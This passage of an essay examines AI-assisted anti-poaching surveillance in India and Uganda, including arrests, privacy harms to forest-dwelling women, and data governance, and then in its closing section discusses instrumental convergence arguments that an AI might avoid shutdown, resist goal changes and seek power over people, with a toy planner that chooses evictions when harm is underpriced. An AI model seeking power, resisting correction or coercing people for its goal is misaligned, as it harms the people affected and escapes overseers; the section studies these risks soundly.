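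The chip can detect people but cannot distinguish poachers from others. Dertien and colleagues call it a "working hypothesis" that staff can make that distinction from the photograph and the location. Their trial had both easy and hard cases. In Dudhwa Tiger Reserve, one camera photographed the same armed group on two dates, the second time with a dead deer. In a forest corridor between two other reserves, three cameras within 300 metres of a village sent daily pictures of people grazing cattle or collecting forest products.

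### The arrests

Samrat Gowda, Similipal's deputy director, told The Hindu that poachers had killed two of his staff the previous year and that the poachers his teams met always had a loaded gun. The reserve then had 100 to 150 of the cameras, which in ten months had helped officials arrest 96 people and seize more than 86 home-made guns. Officials seized nearly one gun for every arrest, compared with about one weapon for every three arrests in Kruger. The cameras therefore seem to have led mostly to hunters rather than to people gathering firewood.

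The strongest evidence that alerts make enforcement safer is from a night in February 2026. Cameras detected a large armed party entering Similipal, and staff from three forest ranges joined a special tiger protection unit to search for them. After hours of pursuit, 39 people surrendered with nine guns and more than 20 bows and arrows, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Backed Cameras Leads To Arrest Of Poachers In Odisha's Simlipal*. Sambad English's *39 poachers surrender with weapons in Odisha's Similipal, thanks to AI cameras* says they came from seven villages. Tathya's *AI Foils Similipal Poaching*, apparently describing the same operation, puts the number of people at 22.

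None of these reports mentions a shot or an injury. The guards at Kaziranga killed many people they met at night, and Odisha has given its forest staff legal protection similar to theirs. At Similipal, the warning gave staff time to gather enough people that the hunters surrendered, which is the benefit Jooste claimed for surveillance in Kruger. This is only one example, and it doesn't show that alerts usually lead to peaceful surrenders.

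Smaller cases have followed the same pattern. At 1:35 one morning in March 2026, an alert sent a team to hide near where a camera had photographed someone. They caught a man who tried to run, and found a muzzle-loading gun and explosives (OrissaPOST, *AI trap helps arrest poacher in Similipal*). In July, forest staff tracked down and arrested four men whom a camera had detected (OrissaPOST, *AI-enabled camera helps nab four poachers in Similipal Tiger Reserve*, 2026). That October, hidden cameras led to six arrests in Kuldiha, another sanctuary in Odisha (Rout, *Hidden Cameras Trap Poachers*, 2026).

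### From a photograph to a house raid

Rangers don't have to catch someone in the forest, because they can use the photograph to look for that person later. Gowda told The Hindu that house raids based on photographs had "given very good results".

Odisha Today's *AI Cameras Help Nab Four Poachers In Similipal Sanctuary* reports that a TrailGuard camera photographed intruders in Similipal's Bhanjabasa range. Forest staff identified four men from the pictures, obtained a warrant to search their homes, and seized three handmade guns, four bows and five arrows there. They converted an existing file on an unnatural death into a poaching case and arranged to bring the men before the chief judicial magistrate in Baripada.

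Odisha Today does not report whether the four got bail. The same court denied bail to three men whom TrailGuard had recorded in 2025 and jailed them to await the next stage of the case, according to Sambad English. They had 17 cartridges and three breech-loading guns, which officials called more advanced than the usual home-made ones. If staff identify the wrong man, he too could be denied bail and spend a long time in jail before anyone tests the evidence at a trial.

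Published descriptions of TrailGuard do not suggest that it recognises faces. People identify the suspects in its photographs, apparently with help from informers. In a September 2025 case, staff used a camera image and "ground intelligence" to find a suspect's house, according to Ommcom News' *AI Trail Cameras Help Forest Dept Nab Poacher In Similipal Sanctuary* (2025). OrissaPOST's *Five poachers held in Similipal after AI camera alert* reports that in another case, officials acted on both the pictures and a tip-off to detain five men at their homes. A neighbour who knows a suspect well may identify him reliably, but one who holds a grudge or wants a reward may not, and mistakes are more likely when the picture was taken at night from above.

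Dertien and colleagues give no error rate for detecting people or for identifying suspects, which is a separate task because detecting a person does not establish who they are. The closest they come is 0.9883, the median probability the software assigned to its tiger detections. This measures the software's confidence in those detections. Measuring its accuracy would also require the number of tigers it missed and the number of other things it wrongly labelled as tigers.

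The search helps guard against mistaken identification, because a gun in the house makes it more likely that staff have the right man. Bows are weaker evidence in villages with a long history of hunting. It would help to know how many people were convicted and how many raids found nothing, but officials have little reason to announce unsuccessful raids, and newspapers mostly report the successes. A dated photograph of someone carrying a gun in the middle of a reserve should make a stronger case in court than the weak ones officers prepared at Kaziranga.

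### Whether poaching has fallen

The Hindu's headline that the cameras "send poaching plummeting" is based on a projection by Gowda, who said poaching could fall by at least 80% if the trend continued. The New Indian Express' *AI cameras bring down poaching in Similipal* (2025) also reports a decrease, based on a case study by the forest department, which runs the cameras.

Arrest numbers can't show whether hunting rose or fell, because they increase when rangers get better at catching people as well as when more people hunt. More than 40 of the 96 arrests came in one December, so the other nine months averaged about six each. The December spike could reflect new cameras, a hunting season or one large group. The party of 39 entered the reserve a year after the headline, so large hunts had not stopped.

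Other serious crimes continued. In March 2026, officials seized the skin of one of Similipal's rare black tigers and arrested nine people, though the main suspect was still at large, according to ETV Bharat's *Rare Melanistic Tiger Skin Seized, Nine Arrested In Odisha's Mayurbhanj* (2026). Later that year, a gang felled more than 150 trees and drove the timber out of the forest. The New Indian Express' *Jharkhand timber mafia enter Similipal forest, chop over 150 trees* attributed this to the local forester being on leave. The forester's absence should have mattered less if the cameras covered the area well.

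If poaching has fallen, the cameras may not be the main reason. The reserve also has 214 anti-poaching camps and about 1,000 protection staff, according to OrissaPOST's *214 anti-poaching camps set up in Similipal* (2026). The department hired 380 local people as protection assistants at 315 rupees a day, and some of them told The Wire that their own work had reduced poaching.

A wildlife census is a more independent test. News Arena India describes one in which staff counted deer and sambar along fixed walking routes, then used about 1,500 camera traps to survey tigers and other carnivores. The National Tiger Conservation Authority, which analyses the data, is less involved with the anti-poaching cameras than the reserve's managers are, although RESOLVE lists it among its partners and clients. A recovery in deer numbers would be encouraging, since people at Similipal have traditionally hunted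 deer for meat, but these numbers also depend on rain, disease and predators.

The alerts could provide better evidence. Managers could count the armed people photographed per hundred camera-nights at the same sites each year, though hunters who discovered those sites would walk round them. They could also use the 500 new cameras, which the reserve planned to install over three or four months, to compare ranges that received them early with those that received them late. The Greater Kruger study tested dehorning in much this way. Dertien and colleagues say future research should examine where and when poaching falls after cameras go up, and Similipal's expansion is a good chance to do that.

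### People with a right to be there

The case for strict enforcement at Similipal is serious. According to Roundglass Sustain, traditional mass hunts and indiscriminate poaching caused an alarming decline in its wildlife, and the reserve has only about 35 to 40 tigers. India's Forest Rights Act of 2006 recognises many rights of forest communities, but not a right to hunt.

The Act protects people who live in the forest or collect things from it. Members of 20 tribal groups live in the reserve's buffer zone, The Migration Story reports, and 43 village assemblies have united to defend their land rights. *‘We will develop our forest villages’* (Jamwal, 2025) describes their opposition to relocation. In Khejuri, activists told Mongabay (2020) that the assembly was the only legal authority over the village's forest and that the forest department couldn't interfere without its consent. A hundred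 families from Khejuri moved about 100 kilometres away, and local people say they were forced to.

A person on camera may therefore be a hunter, a resident walking home or someone gathering firewood legally. In exam-preparation summaries of The Hindu's article, C4S Courses and Legacy IAS report that the cameras have affected villagers who rely on the forest, and that officials are looking for safer ways for them to enter without being mistaken for poachers. C4S Courses adds that fear of wrongful arrest keeps some people from making lawful trips. These accounts are second-hand, but the worry is realistic because cameras in the earlier trial photographed herders and gatherers every day.

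Village assemblies have no say in digital surveillance of forests, according to LiveLaw's *Two Faces Of Same Algorithm*, even though the Forest Rights Act gives them considerable authority over the land. The article also argues that India's data-protection law relies on individual consent and doesn't cover information about a whole community, such as a map of where its members gather food.

The purpose of such cameras can also widen. Hindustan Times reports that a reserve in neighbouring Chhattisgarh is testing AI cameras on towers to look for "encroachers" as well as poachers (*WhatsApp alerts to flag wildlife movement, poaching as Chhattisgarh tests AI cameras*). Whether someone is encroaching can depend on an unresolved land claim, which can't be settled with a photograph.

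### Drones and cameras at Corbett

Trishant Simlai, a researcher at Cambridge, spent 14 months around Corbett and interviewed 270 local people, including many women. He and his colleagues published the results in *The Gendered Forest* (2024). According to Mongabay (2024), the law allows women from nearby villages to collect firewood and grass in some of the outer forest. But the University of Cambridge reports that rangers flew drones over the women to frighten them away.

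A camera trap supposedly there to monitor wildlife also took an accidental picture of a woman relieving herself in the forest, and someone circulated it in local Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Simlai describes this as deliberate harassment.

Domestic violence and alcoholism are widespread in the area, and many of these women had spent long hours in the forest to get away from difficult homes. They talked about their troubles and sang traditional songs as they worked. With cameras on the trees, men from the village might be watching them there too.

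The women also sang for safety while collecting firewood, so that tigers and elephants would hear them coming and move away. Near the cameras they sang and talked more quietly because they didn't know who was watching or listening, which made them more likely to surprise a dangerous animal at close range. A camera could have this effect even if it didn't record sound, as long as the women thought it might.

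A tiger later killed one of the women Simlai had interviewed. In its account, the university doesn't say that she had fallen silent near a camera, so her death can't be blamed on surveillance, though it does show how dangerous the forest is.

Complaining is hard for women whose right to be in the forest is in doubt. Simlai told Mongabay (2025) that the forest department regards some villages of historically disadvantaged groups as encroachments. If a woman from one of these villages complained, officials would first ask what she had been doing in the forest and treat her privacy as secondary.

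### What the interviews can show

In fourteen months, a researcher can learn things that people wouldn't tell a stranger with a questionnaire, particularly about domestic violence or humiliation. Interviews are also the natural way to find out why women stopped singing. Paneque-Gálvez, a researcher in Mexico who commented on the study, says it provides evidence that surveillance technology affects women disproportionately.

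The interviews can't show how often any of this happened. The university doesn't report how many drone flights passed over women, how many intimate photographs were taken, or what share of the 270 people had experienced either. Simlai's work is more detailed than Mashau's survey near Kruger, but it lacks the percentages that the survey produced from a random sample. The interviews also don't show whether tiger attacks became more common after the cameras arrived. That would require attack records from before and after, and some idea of how much time women spent in the forest.

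The rangers' intentions are also harder to establish than the women's feelings. A drone flown low over a group of women could be a threat or a careless search for poachers. The university's account includes no reply from the forest department. Flight logs, video and pilots' orders would help an investigator tell the difference, particularly if they showed the same pilots repeatedly returning to groups of women in places where the women were allowed to be.

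### Human bycatch and how to reduce it

Human bycatch, a term borrowed from fishing, means images or recordings of people captured accidentally by devices installed to monitor animals. It happens in many places, including national parks in Britain, according to the University of Cambridge. The circulated photograph began as human bycatch, but the rangers deliberately aimed their drones at people, and Similipal's alerts are meant to find people.

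*The Gendered Forest* argues that people can easily co-opt conservation technology for other purposes, a problem often called function creep. Chris Sandbrook, one of Simlai's co-authors, and his colleagues want conservationists to consider, before installing a device, whether a less invasive method, such as a survey, would give them the same information. This could work for deer in Similipal's census, because staff can count them on foot, but staff need photographs to tell one tiger from another.

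If cameras are necessary, people should at least know about them. Simlai points out that signs warn people about CCTV in shopping malls and railway stations, but not in the forest. Dertien and colleagues think anti-poaching cameras have to stay hidden, since hunters would avoid a trail if they knew it had one. But they also say that failing to tell residents there are cameras in the area raises ethical questions. A sign at the edge of the forest could warn people about the cameras without giving their locations, and might deter some hunters.

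The women at Corbett fell silent because they could see the cameras, so just telling them the cameras were there wouldn't have helped. They also needed to know what the cameras recorded and who could look at the pictures. Better still, managers could have kept cameras away from the places where women worked, rested or relieved themselves.

Consent is more difficult. Nobody can ask a poacher's permission to photograph him, but a village assembly could agree to cameras in forest its members use and to rules on where the cameras go. Women would need a separate say. At a village workshop on TrailGuard, the men asked most of the questions, and the University of Cambridge says male villagers were among those who misused the technology at Corbett.

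Deleting pictures of people would have prevented the harassment. Software that recognises people could delete these pictures automatically, before anyone saw them, if a camera were used only for counting animals. TrailGuard doesn't necessarily delete them. Images it doesn't transmit can remain on its memory card, so someone who collects the card may still be able to see them.

Anti-poaching cameras have to send pictures of people to be useful, but a reserve can limit who receives them. TrailGuard can deliver photographs through WhatsApp, and once a picture is in a group chat, any member can copy or forward it. A reserve could instead keep the images on a system that records who opens them, delete those of people doing nothing illegal after a few days, and send rangers only a location and a description until they need the photograph. Someone outside the forest department would have to check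 those records, because otherwise the women at Corbett would have to complain to the department that employs the men who flew the drones.

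## Uganda and SERCA: one data platform for thousands of sites

A manager can learn more from a photograph of someone in a forest by checking it against years of patrol logs and arrest reports. Many parks keep such records in SMART and EarthRanger, which their developers are merging into a single program called SERCA. Uganda's wildlife authority, which has close ties to the army, already uses EarthRanger. Critics fear that governments will use the platform to watch citizens as well as poachers. No publicly confirmed case of this seems to exist so far, but the agencies that run the software control most of the safeguards against it.

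### From patrol logs to one live map

Nine conservation groups created SMART in 2011 to help parks collect and analyse field data. Rangers log their routes, the animals they see, any offences and how they responded to those offences. Managers can then check which areas patrols have covered, whether poaching has moved and how ranger teams compare, according to Panthera's *SMART*.

EarthRanger began as a program that Jake Wall, a researcher at Save the Elephants, wrote in 2012 to text wildlife managers when an elephant's GPS collar had not moved for five or six hours (Kirkman, 2026, *How EarthRanger uses AI to help protect endangered species*). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, now develops the software. It can also send an alert when an animal or vehicle crosses a line on the map or approaches a chosen place.

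The site counts in the table come from Mongabay.

| | SMART | EarthRanger |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | Patrols, wildlife sightings, offences and rangers' responses | Positions of animals, rangers and vehicles, plus incidents and sensor alerts |
| When managers usually see them | After the patrol | As events happen |
| Main weakness | Poor live mapping, and a lot of training needed | Less developed tools for analysing patrol data |
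| Sites in 2026 | 1,200 in more than 100 countries | More than 900 in more than 80 countries |

On 10 October 2025 the two groups announced the SMART–EarthRanger Conservation Alliance (SERCA), whose members include WWF, WCS and Panthera. WCS (2025) reported that the two groups together reach more than 2,000 protected and conserved areas in over 100 countries. The counts in the table add up to more than 2,100 sites, but that total counts some sites twice because many organisations use both programs.

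The developers plan to add SMART's functions to EarthRanger, rename the combined program SERCA and phase out SMART. EarthRanger's director, Jes Lefcourt, told Mongabay that the rollout should begin before the end of 2026. Software called Gundi has moved data between the two programs since 2023, so some parks can already combine their records, and SERCA will make this standard practice.

### What a combined record can reveal

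Suppose rangers warn a man for cutting grass in January, a camera photographs him on a trail in March, and a patrol finds a snare near that trail in April. If these facts are in three separate logs, probably nobody will connect them. On a shared map, an officer investigating the snare could look up everyone recorded within a kilometre of it that year. If the list had 40 people and one of them had set the snare, a name picked at random would have a 2.5% chance of being the right one. The list would be a reasonable place to start an investigation but very weak grounds for raiding someone's house.

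How much the officer could find would depend on what the site chose to record. According to EarthRanger's *Self Deployment Guide*, each organisation decides what its forms record, so an arrest report in one park might include a name and village while another gives only a location. The software continuously tracks animals, vehicles and staff, but villagers normally appear in it only when a ranger reports them or a camera photographs them. Someone would have to add phone or vehicle data to follow a villager's movements all day. Schramski and colleagues attach the same condition to their warning about the analysis tool, Ecoscope.

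There are good reasons to join the records. Rony García, who directs biological research for WCS in Guatemala, told Mongabay that parks collect a lot of data but that "very few people are really analyzing what is happening". A manager who can see a collared elephant approaching farms can send someone to turn it back before anyone gets hurt. Live tracking also helps managers find a ranger who is injured or in trouble.

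### The planned AI features

Ecoscope, released in 2025, turns EarthRanger data into maps and charts. Its developers plan to add AI analysis, SMART records and satellite images, according to EarthRanger's *Ecoscope FAQ*. The planned SERCA suite also includes wpsWatch, which sends live alerts from cameras and uses AI "to detect wildlife, people, or threats", according to EarthRanger's alliance page. These plans do not mention recognising individual people.

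Wall wants managers to be able to request an analysis in ordinary language. In the example he gave Kirkman, a manager asks for the number of snares found per kilometre of patrol, and an AI agent writes and runs the code. Lefcourt hopes such analyses will eventually reach staff as alerts, so they can spend less time exploring data and more time reacting to it.

Even if the agent writes the code correctly, the result could be misleading. Suppose two valleys each have 100 snares along 50 kilometres of patrol route. Rangers on foot find 10 in the first valley, and rangers on motorbikes find two in the second. The software would report 0.2 snares per kilometre in the first valley and 0.04 in the second, so the first would look five times worse. Many SMART users now depend on a data analyst, who might notice that the second patrol used motorbikes, but a manager working alone with an AI agent might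 miss it.

The same calculation would work just as well with arrests or sightings of people instead of snares, but a map of "arrest hotspots" would have the bias that critics see in predictive policing.

The Zeitz Foundation, which works with a private rhino reserve in Kenya, is exploring how to forecast poaching risk from EarthRanger data. Its founder, Jochen Zeitz, told Kirkman that he wants deterrence so strong "that poachers won't even try". Deterring poachers would be better for everyone than chasing armed men at night, but, as with PAWS, accurate forecasts alone wouldn't show that anyone had been deterred.

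### Uganda's wildlife authority

The Uganda Wildlife Authority (UWA) is the government agency that manages wildlife inside and outside the country's protected areas. The Law Enforcement and Operations Centre at Murchison Falls houses the EarthRanger equipment that Ugandan authorities use for aerial surveillance of the park.

The political scientist Christopher Day, whom Schramski and colleagues quote, describes Uganda's wildlife sector as an "auxiliary of the national army". He says the state considers it relevant to "regime security" as well as conservation. President Museveni's party has governed since the mid-1980s, and human rights organisations call the political system semi-authoritarian. An agency in this position may see little difference between helping conservation and helping the security forces.

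UWA's spokesperson, Bashir Hangi, gave Schramski and colleagues a practical reason for adopting the technology: "We cannot do conservation work [today] the way we did it 50 years ago." This is hard to dispute in a park as large and thinly staffed as Murchison Falls.

Foreign donors paid for much of the conservation work. Schramski and colleagues traced $77 million in grants, of which donors had paid out about $64 million. Programmes that have since ended accounted for $47 million of that. The figures do not separate surveillance from other conservation spending. EarthRanger is free, so any money for it presumably went on devices, internet connections and staff.

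Schramski and colleagues take the government's 2026/27 budget requests as a sign that Uganda wants more surveillance. The request for a helicopter supports this, since officials list aerial patrols and wildlife surveillance among its uses, along with counting animals and rescuing them from snares. The request for electric fences is weaker evidence, because fences can keep elephants out of crops, which would help some of the people who now need compensation.

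### Gains against trafficking

Moses Olinga, who manages the International Fund for Animal Welfare's work in Uganda, told Schramski and colleagues that joint training and dog units had led to the interception of wildlife products at borders and airports. He gave no totals, and the interceptions came from dogs and better cooperation between agencies, so they are not evidence that EarthRanger works.

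The closest thing to evidence of the platforms' effects comes from Kafue National Park in Zambia. ATTA's *Open-source tools drive anti-poaching gains in Africa* (2025) reports that teams using SMART and EarthRanger together covered more than 210,000 kilometres and apprehended 322 people in 2021. That is about one person for every 650 kilometres. ATTA, a tourism trade body, also mentions reports of fewer threats and of stable or growing carnivore populations. The figures would be more informative alongside those from a similar park without the software. ATTA draws on a study in *Frontiers in Ecology and Evolution*, apparently the one by Lyman (2025), whose contact address is at EarthRanger.

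Finding more offenders also does little to stop traffickers if they can pay to avoid prison. Olinga says that most of the leading suspects in Uganda make plea bargains, and that someone can pay 50 million shillings (about $13,000) and go free with his network intact. Better maps of the parks would mostly help rangers catch more villagers, who could in theory get several years in prison for having a piece of wild meat.

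### Documented and feared function creep

The circulation of a woman's photograph at Corbett is a documented case of function creep, the use of a power or dataset beyond the purpose that justified it. The evidence of function creep with SMART, EarthRanger and Ecoscope is much weaker.

Conservation staff have used EarthRanger against people. Conservation International's *How EarthRanger technology protects wildlife and people* (2024) describes a park where WCS staff recorded poachers' movements and used the data in a case against a poaching network. After a report of elephant poachers nearby, managers also sent out two ranger teams and a plane, but did not find the group. Both were attempts to stop poaching, the software's intended purpose.

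Managers also use it to watch their own staff. Mongabay's *Wildlife management platform EarthRanger goes mobile with new app* (2023) says the platform has helped law-enforcement agencies track rangers. The developers advertise this as a safety feature. If an employer introduced tracking for safety and then used it to punish rangers for taking breaks, that would be function creep.

The larger fear is that a government will use the platform against political opponents or whole communities. Schramski and colleagues warn that it could allow officials to monitor communities, reconstruct people's past movements and share data far beyond conservation. They interviewed dozens of officials in South Africa and Uganda and report no confirmed case of anyone using EarthRanger or Ecoscope outside conservation.

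This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because if a Ugandan officer opened the incident map to look for a protester, the only trace might be in records the authorities hold. But the fear of political surveillance is also somewhat exaggerated. Patrol logs from Murchison Falls would be of little use for finding the organisers of a rally in Kampala, though they would be much more useful against people who live near a park and dispute its boundary.

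The Batwa, an Indigenous people of Uganda's forests, have particular reason to worry. Survival International and other rights groups report that evictions and harassment by wildlife authorities have displaced thousands of people since at least 2001. Schramski and colleagues also describe armed rangers burning Batwa homes in 2013 and arresting people for trespassing on ancestral land. EarthRanger was launched in 2015, so it can't have played a part in those raids. Paul Renaut, a campaigner at Survival International, told Schramski and colleagues that newer tools reinforce a long-standing strategy of eviction.

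If UWA used EarthRanger to find and remove Batwa families living in a park, this might not count as function creep, because UWA sees keeping people out as part of protecting a park. A rule that limited the data to conservation purposes would therefore not protect the Batwa, who would need a rule on what UWA may do to people in the name of conservation.

### Who owns the data and who can see it

EarthRanger's developers promise on its website that "Your data stays yours." A product listing on WILDLABS, an online community for conservation technology, likewise says that the user keeps complete control. The user is the organisation that runs the conservation site. In Uganda, the promise protects UWA's records from Ai2 and other parks, but it gives no rights to villagers who appear in those records.

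The organisation's administrators also decide who gets an account. According to EarthRanger's guide to permissions, they can let one person create arrest reports and another only read them. They can limit a user to the last 7, 16 or 60 days of an animal's or vehicle's movements, or show the full history. One setting hides the most recent day of movements, which would make it harder for a corrupt employee to tell poachers where a rhino is. Another shows a user only incidents within a certain distance of their device, normally about nine kilometres.

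These controls are useful, and a careful park could use them to restrict arrest reports to investigators. But they limit what users can see and don't delete anything. A ranger may see only seven days of tracks while a manager at the same park can see ten years. A proper retention rule would set a date for deleting the names of people who turned out to have done nothing wrong.

Police may not need to make a formal request for data, because an administrator could give an officer an account, and sites can export records or share them with one another. EarthRanger's *Legal and Privacy Policies Overview* lists a licence agreement and a data privacy policy, which bind the developer and the organisations that use the software. In Uganda, though, the organisation holding the data is a law-enforcement agency, so a policy on how Ai2 answers police requests would cover only a small part of the problem.

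The same records could protect villagers. If rangers beat someone or burned a house, their GPS tracks might show they were there, which is better evidence than families at Kaziranga ever had. But the tracks belong to the rangers' employer, so a court or an independent investigator would need a way to obtain a copy that the employer couldn't alter.

### Whether the developer can withdraw the software

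Ai2 has some power over who gets the software. According to Ai2's *Sign up for Ecoscope*, it offers EarthRanger free to "qualified conservation organizations", which must contact the EarthRanger team. Its support staff also review each request for an Ecoscope account. If Ai2 hosts an agency's site, it could presumably also cut the agency off for abusing people.

This would be much harder to enforce against an agency that ran the software itself. In *EarthRanger*, Wall, Lefcourt and colleagues (2024) describe the platform as open-source, meaning that others can use and adapt its code. SMART's web database can already run on a user's own servers, according to Mongabay's *SMART and well connected* (2017). SERCA will have an offline version for sites with data-sovereignty restrictions. A country has good reasons to keep its security records off foreign servers, and an Indigenous community running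 its own reserve might want the same. But local storage means that the developer can't switch the system off, so an abusive agency might lose only updates and technical support.

Withdrawal could also deprive rangers of a tool that helps colleagues find them in an emergency, and managers could lose track of collared animals. The developer would first have to learn about the abuse, which is difficult if it has promised not to look at a site's data.

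Donors used to provide another check. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined human rights protections in American projects against wildlife trafficking by reviewing a sample of 19 awards and doing fieldwork in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania. Agencies that no longer receive American money have less reason to care about its conditions.

The alliance could set conditions of its own. WWF, one of its members, has already accepted a recommendation to write human rights commitments into its agreements with governments. SERCA's licence could require deletion dates, a log of who opens records about people, and an outside auditor who can read that log. Organisations that use only SMART will have to move to new software, so the alliance could ask them to agree to these terms before they transfer years of records.

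## Whether the record is a guide to autonomous systems

PAWS suggests where to patrol and TrailGuard sends photographs, but people still decide whom to stop, search or shoot. Some AI researchers worry about systems that would make these decisions themselves. The history of armed conservation looks like evidence about how such systems might behave.

1. Where people are the main threat to wild animals, control over people helps to protect the animals.
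2. Governments and conservation organisations with the goal of protecting animals gained that kind of control, and some of them used it to hurt people.
3. A capable AI system with the same goal would have the same reason to seek control.

If all three premises are true, a system instructed only to protect animals might try to watch or exclude people, even without any hostility toward them. The first premise is easy to accept, at least for rhinos, and the cases in India and Africa support the second. The third is harder to accept, because an agent can have a reason to do something but stronger reasons not to.

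### Instrumental goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things would be useful to an agent across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because the agent needn't feel any urge. People have no drive to file their tax returns, but most file them because the trouble they'd face otherwise would interfere with their other goals.

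His first example is survival. An agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to stop anyone changing its goal, since a later version with a different goal wouldn't work towards the present one. He also lists resources, better technology and greater intelligence.

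*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the idea a mathematical form. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down has only one outcome, worth 1/2 on average. An agent that can still choose between two outcomes gets the better one, worth 2/3 on average, so it has more power whatever its goal.

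The same reasoning suggests that agents will tend to keep their options open. Suppose shutdown leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. If the agent cares only about the final outcome, and is equally likely to prefer any of the four, shutdown is best for it in only a quarter of cases. Turner and his co-authors proved that in many environments where shutdown is possible, keeping options open is optimal for most goals. They make no claim about when real systems might seek power on a large scale. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the result from perfectly optimal agents to agents that make decisions in many other ways.

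By this definition, a helicopter and the right to search houses both give a park authority power, because either would help with many different aims. Enforcement also takes power from others. Turner and colleagues give physical restraint as their example of having little power, since someone who can't move can't pursue most goals.

### When something useful isn't worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims: that something would be useful to an agent, and that the agent is likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on its usefulness, the time and resources it takes, the risks and the alternatives. An AI system whose only goal was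 to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources first.

Gallow then works out what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. In a single choice between two acts, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. He does find three biases, towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that lead to more choices later. But these are weaker than they sound. The third, for example, isn't even a preference for staying alive. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, it will tend to play, because playing leads to more choices. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also disputes the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that rational agents don't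 in general tend to preserve their goals.

His calculations matter less for parks than for AI in general, because nobody would choose a park system's goal at random. Its goal would be to protect animals in a place where people kill them, so the first premise doesn't depend on a theorem about all possible goals. His distinction between what is useful and what is worth pursuing still applies. Control over people would be useful to a system that protects rhinos, but the system might have an easier way to protect the rhinos.

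In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Each is harder to establish than the one before. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

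He also doubts that theorems about "most" goals predict much. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to go there. If a sensible agent would instead treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of outcomes on each side was never a good guide to its behaviour. An agent that seeks power in Turner's sense is only trying to be in a good position to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or "save the whales".

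The whale example is less reassuring than Thorstad intends. An agent that sincerely wanted to save whales could have a reason to sink whaling ships, and whether it did so would depend on how much it cared about the crews. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about nation-states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor if they place at least a modest value on the welfare of people in other countries. So the third premise depends on what else the agent values. The harm Thorstad mainly addresses is also far larger than any that has happened around a park. A system that evicted 300 families would ruin their lives without threatening humanity, and it would need to pursue power only to a modest degree.

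Thorstad thinks advanced systems are unlikely to be so indifferent. He asked GPT-4o, now an old language model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a language model can recognise when a literal reading of its instructions would be monstrous. But GPT-4o was answering in a conversation, where it gave up nothing by refusing, and a park might not use a language model to make its plans. A program that maximises a score will account for harm to villagers only if somebody has included that harm in the score.

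### A planner with a price on harm

An invented example shows how much depends on that score. A planner can choose one of three policies for a park. Patrols save 100 animals a year and harm no households. Raids on suspected poachers' homes save 130 animals and harm 40 households. Excluding everyone from the land around the park saves 180 animals and harms 400 households. The planner picks the policy with the highest value of

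score = animals saved − λ × households harmed

where λ is the price, in animals, that it places on harming one household.

If λ is zero, exclusion scores highest. PAWS's objective has no term for harm to residents either, though its planner can only choose patrol routes. Exclusion saves 50 more animals than raids and harms 360 more households, so it scores highest when λ is below 50/360, or about 0.14. At that value, harm to about seven households offsets one more animal saved. Raids save 30 more animals than patrols and harm 40 more households, so they score highest when λ is between 0.14 and 30/40, or 0.75. Above 0.75, patrols score highest.

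Suppose dehorning, which cut poaching in Greater Kruger, is added as an option, and that in this park it would save 150 animals and harm nobody. Raids are then worse than dehorning at any value of λ, because they save fewer animals and harm more people. Exclusion saves only 30 more animals than dehorning, so it is the best option only if λ is below 30/400, or 0.075.

| Price λ | Patrols | Raids | Exclusion | Dehorning | Best of the first three | Best of all four |
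|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 | 180 | 150 | Exclusion | Exclusion |
| 0.1 | 100 | 126 | 140 | 150 | Exclusion | Dehorning |
| 0.5 | 100 | 110 | −20 | 150 | Raids | Dehorning |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | −220 | 150 | Patrols | Dehorning |

At a price of 0.1 or 0.5, the planner switches from coercing people to harming nobody, although its goal and values haven't changed. Someone who had seen only the first three options might have concluded that a goal of saving animals leads to evictions and raids. Similarly, the raids in Kruger reflect the options that officials had, or thought they had, as well as what they wanted.

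A more capable planner could find options that people had missed, which might be gentler or harsher. Suppose it discovers a way to save 400 animals by harming 300 households. That option beats dehorning if harm to one household counts for less than 250/300, or about 0.83, of an animal saved. For species with no equivalent of dehorning, such as pangolins, there may be few gentle options.

The penalty also applies only to harm recorded in the planner's data. Suppose the designers set λ at 1, but the park's records contain only one in ten of the households harmed. Exclusion then appears to harm 40 households and scores 140, higher than patrols at 100 and raids at 126. The designers thought they had set a high penalty for harming people, but the planner ranks the options as if λ were 0.1. This is a realistic worry because the rangers who do the harm usually write the records.

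### How a prohibition differs from a price

A large enough benefit can outweigh any penalty for harm. With λ at 1, a plan that saved 1,000 animals and harmed 500 households would score 500, higher than every plan in the table. A prohibition instead removes every plan that harms a household before the planner compares scores, so the number of animals saved makes no difference. Laws against torture work this way, because they apply regardless of how many rhinos a confession might save.

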